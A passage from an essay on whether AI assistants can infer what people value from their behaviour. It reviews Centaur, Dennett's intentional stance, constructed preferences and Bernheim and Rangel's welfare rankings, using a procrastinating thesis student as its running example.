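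Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly matters on familiar experiments. Training raised the typical probability that a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave to a person's actual choice from about 48% to 59%, roughly level with their reproduction of Centaur. Unfamiliar experiments were much harder, and only three of their fourteen trained models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model on them that had not been trained on Psych-101.

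Some critics consider accuracy irrelevant. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of the mind rules out some kinds of behaviour; for example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict such people if they appeared in its training data. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, add that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They gave other language models a description of the two-step task, which psychologists use to distinguish planning from reliance on stored values. Without any training on human choices in the task, these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did in some comparisons.

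The critics are right that Centaur is not an explanation. Oh and Gobet agree, but propose using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. If a hand-built planner predicts far less than that, it is missing something. Lehmen and colleagues report that Binz's group has already used Centaur in this way to improve models that people can read.

### Would a perfect predictor be enough?

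A successor to Centaur that predicted everything the student would do in every situation would give us the student's complete policy. Christiano's easy goal inference problem assumes we already have this policy, but it is compatible with any reward function (Theorem 1). Shah and colleagues' earlier gridworlds provided a small example, in which the best predictor had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

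Orr and colleagues' objection that Centaur can fit any regular behaviour closely parallels Theorem 1, which allows any planner. A theory that ruled out impossible minds would also rule out some planners, but it would not help us choose between the student who misjudges the work and the one who enjoys the rush, since both are possible people.

A very good predictor would still help, because researchers could use it to simulate the student writing this thesis a thousand times, which the real student does only once. They could show the simulated student a record of how long earlier papers took. If the student then started earlier, that would suggest a false belief had caused the delay. If not, it would suggest a taste for late nights or perhaps a habit. This interpretation assumes that choices made with better information are a better guide to what someone wants. Most people would accept that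 assumption, but it doesn't come from the predictor. The simulation would also have to be accurate in situations unlike those in its training data, where Oh and Gobet's models did worst.

A language model can predict people's opinions as well as their behavior. It might predict that the student will allow two weeks, that the supervisor will call this a mistake, and that the student will look back on the last few nights as the best part of the degree. Even if all three predictions were correct, they wouldn't settle whether the assistant should send the warning in the first week.

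## Do people have settled values behind their behaviour?

An assistant deciding whether to warn the student needs to know what the student wants. Every method so far assumes that the student has a definite reward function, even if the planner serves it badly. Christiano suspected that the whole problem might be badly posed, and it would be if people had no such function. Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about whether people have one.

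### Values that explain other values

The most optimistic view comes from de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. Most people have never had to deal with a scorpion in their bedroom, so nothing they have done shows that they would mind one. Yet we can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, wouldn't want one there tonight, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everybody values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx argues that an AI could make the same inference, since many values exist for the sake of others. The value of an outcome o is

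V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is what the person thinks of o for its own sake. The sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects, and Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of x, according to the person's own beliefs.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and staying well at 0, and believes that a vaccination cuts her risk from 40% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her, minus any dislike of needles. An AI that sees her get vaccinated can infer that she dislikes flu, and then predict that she would welcome other things that prevent it.

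De Font-Reaulx objects that someone using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would wrongly conclude that Miriam enjoys being vaccinated. This is a little unfair, because IRL also distinguishes an action's immediate reward from the later rewards it leads to. But the objection has some merit, because reward shaping shows that we often can't tell the two apart from behaviour alone.

The weakest premise is that these chains end in settled values. De Font-Reaulx defines a value as how a person would judge an outcome if they encountered it. This assumes they would judge it the same way however they encountered it. As evidence, De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience that explains motivation as the brain calculating expected value on a common scale. But a brain could do that and still start from different basic values at different times of day.

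Even if the premise is true, an AI would have to assume a list of basic values and know what the person believes about cause and effect. If Miriam refuses the jab, she may not mind flu, or she may think that vaccines don't work. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about a want that rests on a false belief, as a smoker's might. The method also works best where people are alike, as with the scorpion, which hardly anybody wants. It works less well for the late nights, which some students do want.

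### A way of looking at people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer does better to assume it wants to win than to trace its circuits. Dennett didn't think this made beliefs and desires fictions, since the strategy works only on things whose behaviour has the right kind of pattern.

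In an exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said that splitting a person into a planner and a reward is basically an intentional stance, and denied that the split is a natural fact about the world. He uses the stance to extract people's preferences and satisfy them, whereas Dennett uses it to predict people.

The change of purpose matters because a failed prediction gives a reason to revise a reading. If the chess computer keeps giving away its queen, its opponent has reason to drop the assumption that it wants to win. An AI that treats the student as a rule-follower who values nothing will never make a wrong prediction, so it will never have that kind of reason to revise its reading. It would therefore have to assume some other standard for a good reading of a person, such as whether the student would accept the reading on seeing it, or whether acting on it leaves the student with fewer regrets.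 Those two standards could favour different readings, and on this view there needn't be a further fact about which one is right.

### Preferences made on the spot

In their book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic defend the more radical idea that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. The best-known evidence is an experiment they ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino and published in 1973. Slovic's earlier article, also called *The Construction of Preference*, describes one pair of bets, in which each chip was worth 25 cents.

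| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12, for 12 chips | 1/12, for 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12, for 79 chips | 10/12, for 5 chips |

The safer bet and the long shot both gain 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even those who had chosen the safer bet did so 87% of the time. Knowing which of these bets someone chose therefore barely helped predict which they would price higher.

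Random mistakes don't explain this. With β = 1, a reward model fitted to the choices would assign both bets the same reward, while one fitted to the order of the prices would assign the long shot a reward higher by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

In 1979 the economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit preference reversals with a design that addressed 13 possible objections to earlier experiments, including that the experimenters had been psychologists. The reversals persisted. Other researchers later eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That result doesn't show whether people had settled values beforehand, because they may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or the penalties may have taught consistency to people who had no prior preference.

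Prices and choices both seem to be biased, which is a problem for a modeller who treats only the choices as genuine. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the dollars at stake, and reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money. When choosing, people seem to give too much weight to whatever looks most important. In one study of two road-safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic doesn't treat either procedure as the one that reveals what people really want.

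An AI that accepted this view would have to assume that some ways of asking people about their values are better than others, and say why. Its questions would also affect the answers. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who run surveys on the value of the environment should work as "architects" who help build values, not as archaeologists who uncover them. That role is reasonable for a survey with a published method, but more worrying for a chatbot that talks to somebody every day.

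The view has limits, though. Slovic applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers and surgical treatments. *Values and preferences*, a review of this research, points out that "constructed" has more than one meaning, and concludes that all preferences are constructed if the word means only that context affects them. That is a much weaker claim than saying that people had no preference beforehand. People may well make up a price for a gamble when asked, but already dislike scorpions.

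### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists accept that choices depend on context but still look for true preferences underneath. They ask what someone would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

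One method they criticise is meant for doctors who must decide for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctor fits a model of the patient that includes loss aversion and distorted probabilities, sets both to their "unbiased" values, and makes the choice that the corrected model predicts. An AI does much the same when it infers a person's reward by modelling them as a biased planner and then plans for that reward without the bias, so the criticism applies to most of the planners that AI researchers have built.

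Infante and colleagues begin with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Being told you own a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Their main argument concerns Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. Imagine a second Joe with the same feelings but perfect reasoning, memory, information and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose these facts don't settle which is better for him, all things considered. He still feels drawn to the more prominent one, and taking it breaks no rule of reasoning. Removing every error therefore hasn't removed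 the influence of the display, and there was no hidden preference to find.

A realist can reject the supposition and insist that one of the two is better for Joe. But the burden of proof seems to lie with the realist, since Infante and colleagues know of no argument in economics that the facts always determine which option is better. They also accept that some mistakes are clear. Someone who picks the more expensive of two energy suppliers selling the same product has presumably made one. The student's two-week estimate for a five-week paper is wrong whatever the student values, but there may be no hidden rate at which the student trades evenings out against a deadline.

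Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden also criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman, but *On the Econ within* (2016), their reply to his comments, acknowledges that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked. *The econ within or the econ above* defends purification without the inner agent. It relies on *structural* rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of *procedural* rationality (how they reason). This answers the charge of bad psychology but doesn't obviously help with the mug, because either lowering one price or raising the other would make the attitudes fit.

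Infante and colleagues would allow economists to turn inconsistent choices into a usable model, as long as they don't claim to have found what the person really wanted. An AI could do this too, but its designers would have to choose a rule for resolving the inconsistencies. Different rules could price the same mug at $3.12, $7.12 or the midpoint of $5.12, and each of these prices would be consistent.

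### Ranking options without a planner

Economists who advise on policy have to do so without a complete account of the planner, and *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) shows how much they can do. It describes each choice as a menu plus an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect what the person picks but that somebody deciding on their behalf should ignore, such as the wording of a question or the time of asking. Option x ranks above option y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition that counts. If the choices conflict, neither option ranks above the other.

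Someone might sell a mug for $7.12 but value it at only $3.12 when choosing between the mug and money. The mug then ranks above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12. Between those prices there is no ranking, so we don't have to decide which price was the mistake.

The student's first week works the same way. Suppose the student could write, go out or clean the oven on a particular evening, and we ask about the choice either a week ahead or that evening.

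| Options | Choice a week ahead | Choice on the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Write or go out | Write | Go out |
| Write or clean the oven | Write | Write |
| Go out or clean the oven | Go out | Go out |
| All three | Write | Go out |

Writing and going out both rank above cleaning the oven, because the student never cleans it when either is available. Neither writing nor going out ranks above the other. An assistant that followed P* would steer the student away from cleaning the oven, but would have no basis for choosing between writing and going out.

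Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a cycle, so an AI that makes only the changes they support can't end up back where it started. They also prove that no other ranking can settle more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice that counts. The drawback of this caution is that each new condition the AI observes can remove a ranking from P* but can't add one. Bernheim and Rangel accept that people's choices might be so inconsistent across all conceivable situations that they would be nearly useless as a guide.

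Somebody has to decide which choices count as evidence of what a person values. Bernheim and Rangel call these choices "welfare-relevant", and they would exclude any in which the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road because they expect traffic from that side, so their choice isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car. A brain scan or a simple test of what the person knew might justify excluding a choice.

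Nothing like that settles which of the student's two columns to use. If we exclude the choices made on the evening, on the grounds that temptation distorts them, writing ranks above going out. The ranking reverses if we instead exclude the choices made a week ahead, on the grounds that people only appreciate an evening with friends when it is in front of them. Asking the student which choice to trust just adds another choice, also made at a particular time. The normative assumption is now in the definition of "admissible" instead of in the planner.

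The student's false belief about how long papers take causes more trouble because it affects the choices in both columns. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would treat both sets of choices as suspect, so there may be nothing left to rank. For people with severe dementia, whose choices may all be suspect, they suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound. The student's substitutes would be classmates who know how long papers take, and some of them will love working at the last minute.

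So the approach needs some psychology, though much less than a full planner does. To exclude a choice, an AI must know what the person believed when making it, which is part of the planner. It must also decide what counts as the same option. If "going out, chosen a week ahead" and "going out, chosen on the evening" are different options, the student is consistent. But then an assistant can't use either column to decide what to do when it is the one choosing.

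### If preferences are the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct their preferences, and argue that they do so from reasons and values such as health, honesty and beauty. These describe an option much more fully than a preference, which only ranks it against another. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps: the person judges the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as they can, and then acts.

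A single reward number for each option can't always represent a person's preferences. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. An AI that assigned each option a number anyway would wrongly treat one as better, or both as equally good, and could steer the person accordingly.

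This describes more accurately how people deliberate, but it gives the AI more to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little about the values behind them, and suggest using what language models have learned about words like "helpful" inside a more structured model of the person. They also hope that assuming resource rationality will avoid the ambiguity that simplicity couldn't remove. That assumption would rule out the man who hates cake and always eats it, but it wouldn't distinguish between the two students, since both could be making sensible use of limited thought.

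More broadly, they propose that an AI should aim to meet the standards of its role rather than to satisfy a user's preferences. The people the AI affects should negotiate those standards, and a general chatbot's role is to be a good assistant. They argue that much of RLHF already works this way, because raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they want it for themselves. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what someone values. If the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best.

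For the student, that might mean mentioning once that earlier papers took five weeks, and then helping with whatever the student decides. This is sensible advice, and the AI can follow it without settling whether the student likes late nights. But an assistant that never guessed what people wanted would be of little use, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that it would still have to learn each user's preferences. Its role can require it to respect a student who enjoys the rush and to speak up again to one who has lost track of time, but it would still have to work out which kind of student it was talking to.
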